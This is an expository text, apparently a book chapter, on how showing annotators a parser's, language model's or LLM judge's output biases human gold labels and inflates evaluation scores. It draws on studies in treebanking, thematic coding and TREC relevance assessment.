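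The scores are out of date. The parsers date from 2013 and 2014 and were trained on web text rather than learners' essays. A better parser would leave fewer mistakes for reviewers to miss, but we can't infer from that what share of the remaining mistakes they would miss.

### A pull without a known source

Because the reviewers didn't know where an annotation came from, they can't have followed it out of particular trust in parsers, unless they sometimes guessed its source from a mistake no linguist would make. Berzak and colleagues call the effect anchoring, which is a natural reading. Grammar often allows more than one defensible analysis, and a reviewer who sees a plausible one already written down may never think of another.

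The experiment does not rule out that the linguists may have deferred to save effort, since deleting a mark is less work than typing a correction, whoever wrote the original. But it does show that hiding the source is not enough to protect expert labels. If the company in the running example removed the words "judge's verdict" from its form but left "pass" ticked, its experts could still be biased toward "pass".

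### Mistakes that the two parsers shared

Part of each parser's gain appears only on the standard made from its own output, and the rest also appears on the standard made from the other parser's output. RBG scored 82.05% against the human-based standard but 84.86% against the Turbo-based one, whose reviewers never saw RBG's output. Turbo similarly rose from 82.29% to 84.42% on the RBG-based standard. The total gain averages 6.3 points across the two parsers. Of this, 3.9 points appear only on the standard made from the parser's own output, and 2.5 appear on both (the parts don't sum exactly because of rounding).

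The carry-over comes from mistakes that both parsers make. They used different training algorithms but were trained on the same collection of web text, and they gave the same head and relation for 87.34% of words. This agreement rate and their scores imply that they made the same error, measured against the human-based standard, on between 5% and 12% of words, or roughly 30% to 65% of each parser's errors. When a reviewer misses one of these shared errors while correcting Turbo's output, the resulting label also favours RBG.

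Replacing the judge therefore does not reliably fix the problem. Suppose the company's experts labelled 500 answers while seeing judge A's marks, and the company then tests judge B against those labels. B will look too accurate wherever it makes the same mistakes as A. The estimated pass rate does not improve either, because it still centres on the mean of the exposed labels, whichever judge's marks go into the formula.

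New labels from experts who have seen only judge B's marks would have B's bias instead of judge A's. That helps if B is less biased. But if both judges are too lenient toward long answers, for example, the experts will again become more lenient toward them.

Mixing several models doesn't protect against a mistake they all make. Bernhard, Beiner and Hoff (2025), in *Pre-annotation Matters*, built a collection of texts in an Alsatian dialect by having two annotators correct the output of several parsers and a language model, Mistral Large. For each sentence, they chose tools at random and gave each annotator a different one, so that no single tool would influence all the labels. In one sentence, meaning "Mister Hamel stood up all pale", the three tools they compare all misread the past-tense construction as a form of "to be" followed by a description. The annotators caught that mistake, but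 if they had missed it, a different choice of tool would not have helped. The study had no annotation from scratch, so it can't show how much the mixing reduced the tools' influence on the labels.

### Blind rankings of the labels

A bias toward the parser's output might be harmless, or even useful, if it improved the labels. To test whether it did, Berzak and colleagues gave each sentence to the remaining student, who had neither annotated nor reviewed it. Wherever the three standards differed, this student ranked the competing answers, shown in random order without their sources.

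The rankers tended to prefer the human-based answers. They chose them over the Turbo-based answers in 64% of disagreements about tags, 64% about heads and 62% about relations. They chose them over the RBG-based answers in 57%, 61% and 58% of disagreements, respectively, though the 57% result for tags was not statistically significant.

The preference depended heavily on whether the parsers agreed with each other. The next table covers cases where a reviewer had approved a parser's answer that conflicted with the human-based one, and gives the share in which the ranker preferred the human-based answer:

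| Approved answer | Tags | Heads | Relations |
|---|---|---|---|
| From Turbo, with RBG differing | 85% | 79% | 81% |
| From RBG, with Turbo differing | 74% | 78% | 78% |
| The same from both parsers | 52% | 58% | 52% |

When only one parser gave the answer, the reviewer had usually missed a mistake. When both gave it, rankers were almost evenly split, with a small but statistically significant preference for the human-based heads. Many of these shared answers were probably reasonable alternatives.

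Berzak and colleagues therefore suggest that annotators review a parser's answers where several parsers agree and annotate from scratch elsewhere. This could save time with little loss of quality, but it would be a poor way to measure a parser, because annotators would see its mistakes whenever other parsers made the same ones.

Disagreement with a gold standard has since become weaker evidence that the program is wrong. In *THIVLVC*, Pommeret, Wagret and Deret (2026) used Gemini 3 Flash, a Google language model, to revise a conventional parser's analyses of Latin. Two annotators then compared 300 of the system's analyses with the gold standard where the two differed, without knowing which was which. Both annotators preferred the same version in 167 cases, and in 53.3% of those they chose the system's. An expert may therefore have good reason to adopt such a system's answer, so we can't tell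 from the change alone whether the expert was careless or persuaded.

### The human standard has an anchor too

In Berzak and colleagues' experiment, each human-based label came from one student and was reviewed by another. The reviewers left both head and relation unchanged for 94.81% of words. When pairs of students independently annotated 300 newspaper sentences from scratch, they agreed on only 88.32%. The texts differ, so the comparison is rough, but reviewers seem to have accepted many labels they would not have chosen themselves.

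Strictly speaking, the experiment therefore compares labels anchored to a person with labels anchored to a program. The anchoring to a person is unlikely to explain the parsers' higher scores, since a pull toward another student's answers gives no particular advantage to Turbo or RBG. The switch rates above may even be too low, because the second student removed slips from the human annotation, and one person working alone would probably have disagreed with the parsers more often.

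The difference in the number of people matters more for the blind rankings. Two people worked on every sentence of the human-based standard, while the parser-based ones had a single reviewer. Some of the preference for human-based labels may reflect the extra person rather than the absence of a parser.

### Equal accuracy with different mistakes

Other experiments have found that correcting a parser's output does not make labels less accurate, which looks like evidence against a harmful influence. Mikulová and colleagues had four annotators label Czech texts both from scratch and by correcting parser output, with no one annotating the same text twice. Without other aids, the labelled attachment score was 95.0% when annotators corrected a strong parser and 94.5% when they started from scratch, well within the margin of error. Agreement on relations, measured by Cohen's kappa, was higher with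 correction (0.99) than from scratch (0.96). Mikulová and colleagues attribute the greater consistency to the parser's influence on annotators' judgments, but conclude that it did not reduce quality.

The people who set the guidelines produced the standard of correctness by comparing all four annotations of each text and settling the differences. The standard depended partly on the parser, because two of the four annotations had started from its output. The other two would have exposed many of the parser errors that the correcting annotators missed, so the finding on accuracy is probably sound for a parser this good.

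But an expert's accuracy doesn't show whether their labels will give a fair evaluation of a tagger. Suppose the tagger is wrong on 5% of words and the expert on 2%. If the expert's mistakes are random slips on words the tagger got right, the two disagree on 7% of words and the tagger looks worse than it is. If the expert's mistakes are all copied from the tagger, they disagree on 3% and the tagger looks better than it is.

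*Influence of Pre-annotation on POS-tagged Corpus Development* (Fort and Sagot, 2010) describes an experiment in which two annotators tagged 50 English sentences by hand and later tagged them again starting from a program's output. With a good tagger, the more accurate annotator scored 98.2%, almost the same as the 98.4% achieved by hand. But the mistakes, which were mostly random when tagging by hand, became more systematic with the tagger. For example, past participles were marked as adjectives, a mistake the tagger itself tended to make.

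With a weak tagger, which was right on 81.6% of words, the same annotator's accuracy fell from 98.1% to 95.8%. Fort and Sagot attribute this to lapses in concentration, because the mistakes were obvious. Both annotators said they had concentrated harder without a tagger's help. The less accurate annotator improved by 3 points with the good tagger and 0.6 with the weak one. The study had two annotators and 25 sentences per tagger, too few to establish how common either pattern is, and both annotators had seen the sentences before.

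### When corrections measure progress

Some projects judge whether a model is good enough by how much correction its output needs. Pizzorno (2026), the only expert in *Correction as Annotation*, spent 33 hours correcting a parser's output for 1,804 sentences from medieval Latin inventories. After each batch of about 200 sentences, Pizzorno retrained the parser on all the corrections so far. The share of words that needed correcting fell from 54% to between 14% and 18%. Pizzorno recommends using this share to decide when to stop, because it requires no separate test set.

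However, an exposed expert's correction rate is $1-s$ times the rate at which an unexposed expert would disagree with the parser, where $s$ is the switch rate defined earlier. The correction rate falls when the parser improves, but also when the expert becomes more willing to accept its output. If an unexposed expert would disagree on 20% of words, a rise in the switch rate from 0.1 to 0.3 would lower the correction rate from 18% to 14% without any improvement in the parser.

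Pizzorno also tested each version on 200 separate sentences, where the labelled attachment score rose from 48% to 92%. A gain that large must mostly be real, but the final score may still be too high because the expert made those test labels by correcting a parse as well. Pizzorno analysed over 99% of the words in repeated phrases the same way across batches, but this doesn't show that the labels are free of the parser's influence, since a parser trained on the earlier corrections would often have proposed the same analysis again.

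## Crowd workers and specialists coding documents from suggested themes

Social scientists code documents by marking which themes from a list, called a codebook, appear in each passage. Careful readers often mark different themes in the same passage, so a theme that a model suggests is rarely clearly wrong.

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara measured how readily people accept such suggestions in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, the experiment with 410 annotators mentioned earlier. They mainly used 200 quotes from small-group conversations among New Yorkers about COVID-19 and vaccination. Community workers had written a codebook of 20 themes, such as "Family & Friends" and "Mistrust or Skepticism". Annotators from the recruitment website Prolific coded about 20 quotes each. Five people coded each quote, and a theme counted as present if at least three chose it.

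Each annotator worked under only one of these conditions:

- In the control condition, annotators saw no suggestions.
- In the second, a list of GPT-4's themes appeared below the quote, headed "Suggested tags:".
- In the third, the same list had the heading "Suggested tags from AI:".
- In the fourth, the interface had already highlighted GPT-4's themes among the answer options.

The researchers repeated the plain-list condition with suggestions from Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, and again with GPT-4 on 200 quotes from conversations in Boston. They collected over 7,000 annotations in total.

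### How often people adopted GPT-4's themes

The next table gives the share of GPT-4's themes that annotators also chose in the New York data, as a range across the three forms of suggestion.

| Annotators choosing the theme | Without suggestions | With suggestions |
|---|---|---|
| At least 3 of 5 | 40% | 81–87% |
| At least 4 of 5 | 24% | 56–65% |
| All 5 | 8% | 28–38% |

Annotators unanimously accepted 38% of GPT-4's themes when those themes were already highlighted. Llama's suggestions had a weaker effect. A majority of annotators accepted 65% of its themes, and all five accepted 30%.

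Any two groups of five annotators will differ somewhat by chance, but chance would not move three groups so far in GPT-4's direction.

Without suggestions, majorities rejected 60% of GPT-4's themes. If the exposed groups would otherwise have done the same, their majorities switched on between 68% and 78% of those themes. Individuals may have switched much less often. If two of a group's five members would have chosen a theme anyway, only one of the other three has to switch to create a majority. When each of those three has a 30% chance of switching, that happens 66% of the time. The measure also covers only the themes that GPT-4 suggested, so it can't show whether people dropped themes that GPT-4 had left out.

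Telling people that the suggestions came from AI made little difference. Annotators rated the suggestions about equally helpful with and without the disclosure and spent almost the same time on each quote (79 and 78 seconds). The share of GPT-4's themes that won a majority varied by no more than six percentage points across the three forms of suggestion.

Disclosure therefore looks like a poor safeguard. But the comparison can't separate anchoring from deference, because annotators who saw the unattributed list may have guessed that a model wrote it, or assumed that the researchers did.

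### Checks that did not detect the influence

Annotators of the New York quotes averaged 54 seconds per quote without suggestions and 66 to 91 seconds with them, although Schroeder and colleagues had predicted that suggestions would make people faster. Part of the extra time may have been spent answering an added question about how helpful the suggestions were.

The researchers also mixed two comprehension questions into each person's task. Annotators failed 11.6% of these overall, with no significant difference between conditions. An evaluator who tried to detect copying by looking for failed questions and unusually fast work would have noticed nothing wrong.

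This isn't surprising given how the researchers chose the check questions. For New York, they used quotes and themes on which 13 or 14 of 15 earlier annotators had agreed. An annotator can answer such questions correctly by reading the text and still follow the model whenever the text is ambiguous.

### What happened to the models' scores

Schroeder and colleagues then scored the models against the crowd's labels, as an evaluator would. They used F1, a measure that combines precision and recall. For a single theme, precision is the share of the model's positive labels that the answer key confirms, and recall is the share of the key's positive labels that the model finds. F1 is their harmonic mean:

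$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}.$$

Here $TP$ is the number of quotes to which both the model and the key assign the theme, $FP$ the number to which only the model does, and $FN$ the number to which only the key does. Quotes to which neither assigns the theme don't affect F1, which matters when a theme is rare. If a theme appears in 4 of 200 quotes, a model that never assigns it is right on 98% of the quotes but has an F1 of zero.

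GPT-4's average F1 across the 20 themes was 0.47 against the unexposed crowd's labels and 0.79 against labels from people who had seen its plain list. Llama's rose from 0.44 to 0.79 when the annotators had seen Llama's suggestions. The models' labels were the same in both comparisons, so the whole gain came from differences in the human labels used to score them.

The gain varied a lot between themes. On "Health Education & Support", GPT-4's score rose from 0.20 to 0.76. On "Discussion of post-pandemic future", it stayed at 0.81, perhaps because GPT-4 and the unexposed crowd already understood that theme similarly. Exposure can therefore hide disagreement between the model and people on the themes where an evaluator most needs to know about it.

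GPT-4 and Llama agreed with each other (average F1 of 0.62) more than either agreed with the unexposed crowd workers. An answer key influenced by one model would therefore probably raise the other's score too, as with the two parsers.

### "Basing decisions on data"

One theme in the New York codebook, "Basing decisions on data", covers speakers who mention considering data or research when deciding about vaccination. The unexposed crowd found it in 4 of the 200 quotes, which made it the rarest of three "intrinsic motivations". The crowd that saw GPT-4's plain list found it in 19, tied for second with "Getting back to normal". A health department might conclude from the first set of labels that publishing more data would persuade few people, and from the second that it would persuade many.

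The published F1 scores for this theme make it possible to work out where the extra labels came from:

| | Unexposed crowd | Exposed crowd |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and the crowd assign the theme | 4 | 15 |
| Only GPT-4 does | 14 | 3 |
| Only the crowd does | 0 | 4 |
| GPT-4's F1 | 0.36 | 0.81 |

These counts imply that GPT-4 assigned the theme to 18 quotes. The paper lists 12 elsewhere, but that figure can't be right for this comparison, because 12 labels could score at most 0.77 against the 19 from the exposed crowd.

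GPT-4 found all four of the unexposed crowd's quotes and added 14 others, so its precision measured against that crowd was 22%. The exposed crowd accepted at least 11 of the 14 additions, which raised GPT-4's apparent precision to 83%.

Suppose an evaluator used GPT-4 to code thousands of such quotes, then used these 200 to correct GPT-4's 9% rate for the theme. The correction would lower the rate to 2% with unexposed labels but raise it to 9.5% with exposed labels.

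The earlier bias formula can't produce that last figure, because even if people always switched, the estimate would only reach GPT-4's own 9%. The excess comes from the four quotes to which the exposed crowd assigned the theme but GPT-4 did not. These could be due to chance, or people who kept seeing the theme suggested may have begun to apply it more freely elsewhere. If they did, hiding the model's answer on some items would not fully protect the labels for those items when the same people saw its answers on others.

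F1 doesn't directly measure errors in a theme's frequency. A model can reach a moderate F1 while assigning a theme far too often, or while assigning it the right number of times but to some of the wrong quotes. *Not in My Backyard* (2025), a study of attitudes to homelessness, therefore reports the gap between model and human frequencies alongside F1. This is good practice, but the human frequencies must come from coders who haven't seen model suggestions, or the gap will look too small.

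### Specialists are influenced too

Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that crowd workers on a deliberately ambiguous task may be unusually easy to influence. They ask whether people who know more about the subject would be more willing to reject a model's suggestions.

Choi, Akter and colleagues (2024) had already tested specialists in *The LLM Effect*. The specialists drew up a list of topics for documents about AI policy in India and then assigned topics to the text, with or without a model's suggestions. Their agreement with the model was 43.9% without suggestions and 71.5% with them. If these are simple agreement rates, the suggestions roughly halved the specialists' disagreement with the model.

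Two of the same researchers took part in a follow-up with a warning added. Akter, Hunter and colleagues (2025), in *Costs and Benefits of AI-Enabled Topic Modeling in P-20 Research*, had six analysts code school improvement plans, documents in which Missouri principals set goals for their schools. The analysts coded some plans alone, some with a model's suggestions, and some with suggestions and an explicit instruction to be sceptical because of anchoring:

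| | Alone | With suggestions | With suggestions and a warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the model | 54.6% | 73.4% | 71.4% |
| Model's apparent precision | 0.68 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Model's apparent recall | 0.55 | 0.69 | 0.67 |
| Agreement between analysts (Cohen's kappa) | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.69 |
| Words coded per minute | 74 | 71 | 90 |

The agreement figures imply a switch rate of about 0.41 without the warning and 0.37 with it, so analysts who had just read about anchoring switched toward the model's suggestions almost as often as those who had not.

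The order of the conditions leaves some doubt about the warning's effect. The researchers rotated the plans so that each one appeared in every condition, but every analyst worked alone first, then with suggestions, then with the warning. The analysts may already have formed a habit of accepting suggestions by the time they read the warning. Practice might also explain why they worked fastest in the last condition.

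These switch rates are lower than the crowd's 68% to 78%, but the difference may not mean that expertise gives some protection, because none of these experiments put specialists and crowd workers on the same task. The studies also used different documents and measures of agreement. The crowd's figures describe majority votes of five people and count only themes that GPT-4 suggested.

### Did the topic frequencies change?

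Akter and colleagues found no statistically significant change in how often analysts assigned any of the 13 topics. They conclude that analysts did not rely too heavily on the model. This would reassure anyone who only wanted to know how common each topic was.

But the experiment was too small to support that conclusion. Analysts with suggestions assigned the attendance topic 3.6 percentage points less often than analysts working alone, with a standard error of 6.7 points. The experiment could easily have missed a real shift of several points.

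The paper's estimates for all 13 topics add up to about 1.92 topics per paragraph for analysts working alone and 1.25 for the model. With suggestions, the analysts assigned 1.66, which is 40% of the way from their unaided figure to the model's. The bias formula predicts 41%, given the switch rate implied by the agreement figures.

The match may be partly luck, because the estimates are noisy. When warned, analysts assigned 1.99 topics per paragraph, slightly more than when working alone, although their agreement with the model hardly fell. The warning may have encouraged them to add their own topics, but the practice they had gained by then could explain the increase equally well.

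The model may also have influenced the codebook. Before coding began, pairs of analysts drew up topic lists from a separate set of plans. The pair without suggestions produced 15 topics, of which 4 matched the model's list of 8. The pair with suggestions produced 8 topics with 3 matches, and the pair with suggestions and a warning produced 11 with 7 matches. All six analysts then agreed on the final 13 topics. Four of the six had seen the model's list, so even the labels that analysts later assigned without suggestions came from a codebook the model may have shaped.

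The pairs are too small to show that the warning caused the larger number of matches. Group discussion seems to have helped, though. The final list shared only 4 topics with the model's, and the analysts rejected two of its suggestions, "Education" and "School Improvement Planning", as too broad.

### Adopting a suggestion is not the same as switching

Adoption rates can make experts look more influenced than they are. In *Large Language Models Are Effective Human Annotation Assistants*, Gu, Li and colleagues (2026) worked with the team behind the Global Terrorism Database, which records attacks from news reports. All the annotators had at least a master's degree and a background in terrorism or political violence. They recorded nine facts from each of 212 sets of documents, such as the country, the weapon and the number of people killed. When they could see GPT-4o-mini's answers, they adopted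 60% of them and took 25% less time.

Without seeing the model's answers, the experts gave the same ones about 55% of the time. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the 55% counts only answers that match exactly, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. An expert who wrote "police car" where the model wrote "police vehicle" counts as disagreeing, but might have accepted the model's wording. If the figures were directly comparable, the experts would have switched on only about 11% of their disagreements.

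The adoption rate also varied with how clearly the codebook defined the question. Experts accepted 92% of the suggested countries but only 40% of the suggested locations. For one attack in Myanmar, the model named an administrative area, but the experts wanted the village. A country is usually clear from the report, so the experts would probably have chosen most of the accepted countries without any suggestion.

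A switch rate would be most useful for the facts that a report leaves out. Gu and colleagues tested eight models on such cases, and most recognised only about a quarter of the missing facts as missing and supplied an answer for the rest. An expert who adopts an invented casualty count adds a false number to the database, but the overall 60% doesn't distinguish this from agreeing that an attack took place in Pakistan.

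### The same people, before and after

A researcher can measure switching more directly by having the same people work both with and without suggestions. *ChatGPT, why can't anyone afford a house?* (Francis, Leuzinger and colleagues, 2026) did this with social media comments about the housing market. Annotators recorded how concerned each commenter was, which factors the commenter thought affected affordability, and what the commenter said made things better or worse. They worked without suggestions in the first round, then corrected labels that a language model had filled in for the second.

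Annotators agreed with each other much more in the second round. The frequencies of the labels and the combinations in which they appeared also changed significantly. The model's own labels did not shift in a similar way between the rounds. This makes it less likely that the changes came from different kinds of comments in the second round, because those should have changed the model's labels too.

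As in the Penn Treebank test, the fixed order allows another explanation. By the second round, the annotators might have settled on common interpretations of vague categories, become more consistent, or grown tired and started choosing the obvious label. Any of these changes could raise agreement or alter the frequencies without any influence from the model. The model's stable labels can't rule these changes out, since the model doesn't learn from the first round.

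How much practice matters seems to depend on the task. In *How Annotation Trains Annotators* (2026), people identified techniques of social influence in texts, then repeated some of the work after a long period of annotation. They became faster, but Krippendorff's alpha (another measure of agreement beyond chance) only rose from 0.319 to 0.327. In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset* (2025), correlations among annotators were very low the first time, but two annotators who scored the same 250 texts a second time reached a correlation of 0.678. Agreement can therefore rise substantially between rounds without pre-annotation.

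A better design has half the annotators start with the model's labels and the other half start without them, so that practice affects both conditions equally. Gutiérrez, Gutiérrez-García and Blanco-Murillo used this counterbalanced order in *Does AI Assistance Preserve or Collapse Disagreement?*, in a pilot on ambiguous video labelling. But people who start with the model's labels may keep using its interpretations when they work alone, which would make the effect of exposure look too small. Schroeder and colleagues avoided both practice effects and this carryover by using different people in each condition, though this requires far more people.

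### Agreement between annotators

As with the parsers' output, shared suggestions can raise agreement between annotators without making their labels better.

Suppose two experts working alone disagree with each other on 20% of the company's answers, and on another 8% they agree with each other but not with the judge. Each expert then disagrees with the judge on 18% of answers, as in the main example. If both see the judge's marks and switch independently at rate $s$, they disagree with each other on a share

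$$(1-s)(0.20 + 2s \times 0.08).$$

At a switch rate of 0.5, this is 14%, so their agreement rises from 80% to 86%. It rises to 90% if, whenever both would have opposed the judge, its reasons persuade both of them or neither.

*Hybrid Annotation for Propaganda Detection* (2025) shows how easily researchers can overlook this effect. Three annotators labelled tweets after seeing phrases that a language model had marked as propaganda, along with its detailed labels and explanations. The interface hid only the model's overall label for the tweet. The paper describes one tweet on which all three annotators agreed as "confirming its reliability". It also reports a kappa of 0.84 between the annotators' majority label and the model's overall label, and calls this strong agreement. But annotators could often have inferred the hidden label from the explanations. Where no two annotators agreed (3% of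 tweets for the broad categories and 10% for the finer ones), the researchers used one of the model's predictions as the human label, which could only raise the kappa.

*DyMT-ESB* (2026), a test of social bias in chatbots, handles a similar result more carefully. Annotators first labelled conversations on their own, and agreement between their majority label and a language-model judge's label was 0.79. They then saw the judge's label and reasons for only the cases where they had disagreed with it, and decided whether its label was acceptable. Counting accepted labels as agreement raised the figure to 0.97. The paper uses the first figure as its measure of agreement and warns against treating the second as independent evidence, because accepting a label is a much weaker judgement than choosing it.

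## Government assessors regrading search results scored by a language model

Researchers who build search engines have long relied on expert labels collected by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which has run an annual evaluation, the Text Retrieval Conference (TREC), since 1992. In 2024, NIST assessors graded some search results on their own and others after seeing a language model's grade.

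### How NIST grades search results

Teams that enter TREC receive the same documents and topics, which are statements of what a searcher wants to know. *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025) describes a collection of 113 million web passages and gives "how taylor swift's age affects her relationships" as an example topic. For each topic, a team's search system returns a ranked list of 100 passages.

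Nobody could grade every passage for every topic, so NIST pools the top results from many systems, has its assessors grade the pool, and counts everything outside it as not relevant. According to Soboroff and Awad (2026) in *The 34th Text REtrieval Conference*, most of these assessors are retired intelligence analysts, and NIST trains them for each task. Soboroff estimates in *Don't Use LLMs to Make Relevance Judgments* that the work takes six contractors two to four weeks.

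The grades serve as a reference because trained people read the passages with the searcher's need in mind, and because the same grades apply to every system. Assessors disagree with one another, and sometimes with their own earlier grades. But as Soboroff and Awad explain, comparisons between systems stay stable when the grades change, so researchers can still use the grades to find out which search methods work better.

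### The four procedures

In the 2024 study, the organizers of a TREC track and NIST staff compared four ways of grading the results of 77 systems. They used Umbrela, an open-source tool that prompts a language model to grade a passage as irrelevant, related, highly relevant or perfectly relevant. The procedures were:

- Fully manual: assessors graded the pool without any help from Umbrela.
- Filtered: assessors graded only the passages that Umbrela had called at least "related", without seeing its grades.
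- Filtered with the grade shown: assessors graded passages that had passed the same filter, and saw Umbrela's grade for each.
- Fully automatic: Umbrela's grades stood alone.

Both filtered procedures discarded passages by the same rule, so the difference between them isolates the effect of seeing a grade. Comparing the last filtered procedure with fully manual grading would mix that effect with the effect of discarding passages.

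The study scored each system with nDCG@20, which rewards a system for placing highly graded passages near the top of its first 20 results. If $g_i$ is the grade of the passage at rank $i$, then

$$\text{DCG@20} = \sum_{i=1}^{20}\frac{g_i}{\log_2(i+1)},$$

and nDCG@20 is this sum divided by its value for the best possible ordering. The top passage counts in full, the one at rank 3 counts half, and the one at rank 20 counts less than a quarter.

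To compare two rankings of the systems, the researchers used Kendall's tau. Take every pair of systems, and let $C$ be the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order and $D$ the number they put in opposite orders. Then

$$\tau = \frac{C-D}{C+D}.$$

Identical rankings have a tau of 1, and unrelated rankings have a tau near 0. Without ties, the share of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders is $(1-\tau)/2$.

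The next table compares the system rankings from each human procedure with those from Umbrela's grades. For the per-topic figure, the researchers ranked the systems on each topic, calculated tau, and averaged the tau values. For the system-level figure, they averaged each system's score over all topics and then ranked the systems once.

| Procedure | Per-topic tau | System-level tau |
|---|---|---|
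| Fully manual | 0.553 | 0.890 |
| Filtered | 0.616 | 0.885 |
| Filtered with the grade shown | 0.718 | 0.867 |

On a single topic, grades from assessors who had not seen Umbrela's grades ranked about 19% of system pairs in the opposite order from Umbrela, compared with about 14% for assessors who had seen them, a reduction of roughly a quarter. This difference doesn't measure how often assessors switched grades, because an assessor can change many grades without reversing any pair of systems, or reverse several pairs by changing the grade of one passage near the top of the results.

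The comparison has a serious weakness because each procedure covered different topics, and the assessors chose which topics to work on. Tau is higher on a topic where some systems do very well and others fail, since even careless grading will separate them. If the topics graded with Umbrela's help were of this kind, some of the rise from 0.616 to 0.718 was not due to exposure.

The study also did not have a second person assess the same topics. Rankings from two people working independently might have had a per-topic tau of 0.55 or 0.8, so we can't tell whether the fully manual figure reflects a poor model or ordinary disagreement between people about relevance.

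### Why the ranking of systems hardly moved

Averaging over topics removes much of the disagreement between the assessors and the model. Suppose the assessors' grades put system A ahead of system B by 0.05 on every topic, and Umbrela's errors shift that gap up or down at random, with a standard deviation of 0.15. On one topic, Umbrela would put B ahead 37% of the time. Over 25 topics, the standard deviation of the average error falls to 0.03, so Umbrela would put B ahead only 5% of the time.

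Exposure can therefore change the order of few pairs of systems. By the earlier formula for comparing two systems, the difference between their scores under exposed labels is a blend of the difference under the experts' unexposed labels and the difference under the judge's labels. If both differences favor system A, so does any blend of them. The formula is only approximate for nDCG, because changing the grades also changes the best possible ordering. The 77 systems form 2,926 pairs, and fully manual grading and Umbrela order only about 160 of them differently. Even if assessors copied every Umbrela grade, only those pairs could change order.

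System-level correlation is a poor test for exposure. Exposure should have raised the correlation, but it was slightly lower when assessors saw the model's grades, by the equivalent of about 26 pairs of systems. This is most likely because the topics were different.

Errors that favour the same system across topics do not average out. Errors that raise every system's score equally cancel in comparisons, but they still make the scores wrong. If assessors find 60% of system A's results relevant and 50% of B's, while the model finds 80% and 70%, a switch rate of 0.5 would produce scores of 70% and 60%. A buyer would still choose A, but would overestimate how often it returns relevant results by 10 percentage points.

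### The same order at a higher level

*Overview of the TREC 2025 Retrieval Augmented Generation (RAG) Track* (Upadhyay, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) includes a real case of this from the following year's track. One score for a written answer is the share of essential facts that it fully states. NIST's assessors and a language model both checked answers from 20 systems against the same lists of facts. The model scored all 20 systems higher than the assessors did, with an average of about 0.34 compared with the assessors' 0.25.

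The order of the systems changed much less. Rankings by this score agreed more closely here than when the organizers also automated earlier steps. The top two systems swapped places, though. One led by 0.39 to 0.37 on the assessors' grades, while the other led by 0.50 to 0.48 on the model's.

Upadhyay and colleagues also had a group of five models grade passages on a five-point scale. Across 22 topics, the search system rankings based on these grades closely followed the assessors' rankings. But in a separate task, teams submitted their own automatic grades, and the best of 36 submissions had an agreement fraction with the assessors of only 0.30 to 0.34. That measure counts ties separately, so it isn't the share of identical grades, but it is low for grades that could seem reliable if judged only by how they rank systems.

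Dietz, Zendel and colleagues (2025) warn against this mistake in *LLM-Evaluation Tropes*. They cite research on conversational systems in which the ranking of systems matched people's perfectly, but the correlation on individual labels ranged from 0.12 to 0.61, depending on the metric. The individual labels matter to an evaluator correcting a judge's average score, because the correction term is calculated from them.

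The 2025 results don't retest the effect of exposure. For passages, Upadhyay and colleagues report only manual and automatic grades. For written answers, even the most manual procedure used lists of facts that language models had drafted and assessors had edited. Soboroff and Awad instead say that assessors started each list by supplying a short sentence for each relevant document. If models did write the drafts, the assessors were correcting a model's output, much as the linguists corrected a parser's, and the baseline was at least partly exposed.

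### Passages that no assessor saw

Filtering can bias the results even if assessors never see Umbrela's grades. If a passage answers the topic in unfamiliar words and Umbrela grades it irrelevant, either filtered procedure counts it as not relevant without sending it to an assessor. Better assessors, or more of them, wouldn't correct the error because they would never see the passage.

The earlier formula for unequal switch rates covers this case, because a filter has the same effect as experts who always accept the judge's "fail" ($s_{\text{fail}} = 1$). In the main example, unexposed experts would pass 70% of the company's answers, including some that the judge fails, which make up 4% of all answers. If the company accepted every "fail" from the judge and sent its experts only the remaining answers, it would report a pass rate of 66%.

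If the experts also see the judge's marks and accept half of its mistaken passes, the estimate rises by 7 points and the company reports 73%. Filtering lowers the estimate here while exposure raises it, so the combined error happens to be smaller than the error from either one alone. Hiding the judge's marks from the experts would move the estimate from 3 points too high to 4 points too low.

Filtering also automatically raises agreement between assessors and the model, because the discarded passages get the model's grade. This may explain why per-topic tau was 0.616 with filtering and 0.553 without, although the topics differed in this comparison too. About two fifths of the rise from 0.553 to 0.718 occurred between the two procedures that hid the grade, so comparing only the first and last figures would overestimate the effect of exposure.

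Assessors who know about the filter might treat it as a weak hint of relevance, since the model has already labeled every passage they see at least "related".

TREC has always left most documents ungraded, but ordinary pooling does less damage than letting a single model decide what to discard. Soboroff and Awad report that the relevant documents missing from early pools were spread evenly across systems. In one year's collection, removing the relevant documents that only one system had found changed that system's score by 0.5% on average and 3.5% at most. Those pools drew on many different systems, whereas discards by a single model mainly hurt systems that find relevant passages the model misses.

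The size of the loss can be measured because assessors using the fully manual procedure graded passages that the filter would have removed. NIST's *2024 RAG Search Track* (2025) provides the grades with a code that records the procedure and which grade the assessor saw. Assessors in the study were usually stricter than Umbrela, which suggests that the model wrongly approved more passages than it wrongly discarded. Also sending experts a random sample of the rejected items would meet the earlier condition that every item has some chance of a label.

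### Checking citations without a filter

Another experiment from the 2024 track avoids the complication of filtering. Thakur and colleagues had NIST assessors judge whether a cited passage gave full, partial or no support to a sentence in a system's answer. The assessors graded 6,742 sentences on 22 topics without seeing a model's label. On 14 other topics, they graded 4,165 sentences after seeing the label from GPT-4o, an OpenAI model.

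Assessors gave the same label as GPT-4o 56% of the time when they worked alone and 72% of the time when they could see its label. If the two sets of topics were equally difficult, the switch rate was about 0.37, the same as for the analysts who coded school plans after a warning about anchoring.

The assessors seem to have switched to GPT-4o's label mainly when the disagreement was small. The largest disagreements, in which GPT-4o found full support and the assessor found none, made up 5.9% of labels without exposure and 6.3% with it. An assessor who finds no support for a sentence in the passage probably isn't persuaded by a label of "full", but may well accept "partial" instead of "none" when the passage touches on the subject.

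Counting full support as 1 and partial support as a half, the published totals give an average of 0.53 for assessors working alone and 0.64 for GPT-4o on the same sentences. On the other topics, the averages were 0.56 for assessors and 0.65 for GPT-4o. The gap narrowed by about a fifth, while the rate of disagreement fell by more than a third. The different topics might explain why the gap narrowed less, but so might the pattern of switching, because the extreme disagreements that remained affect the average twice as much as the small ones.

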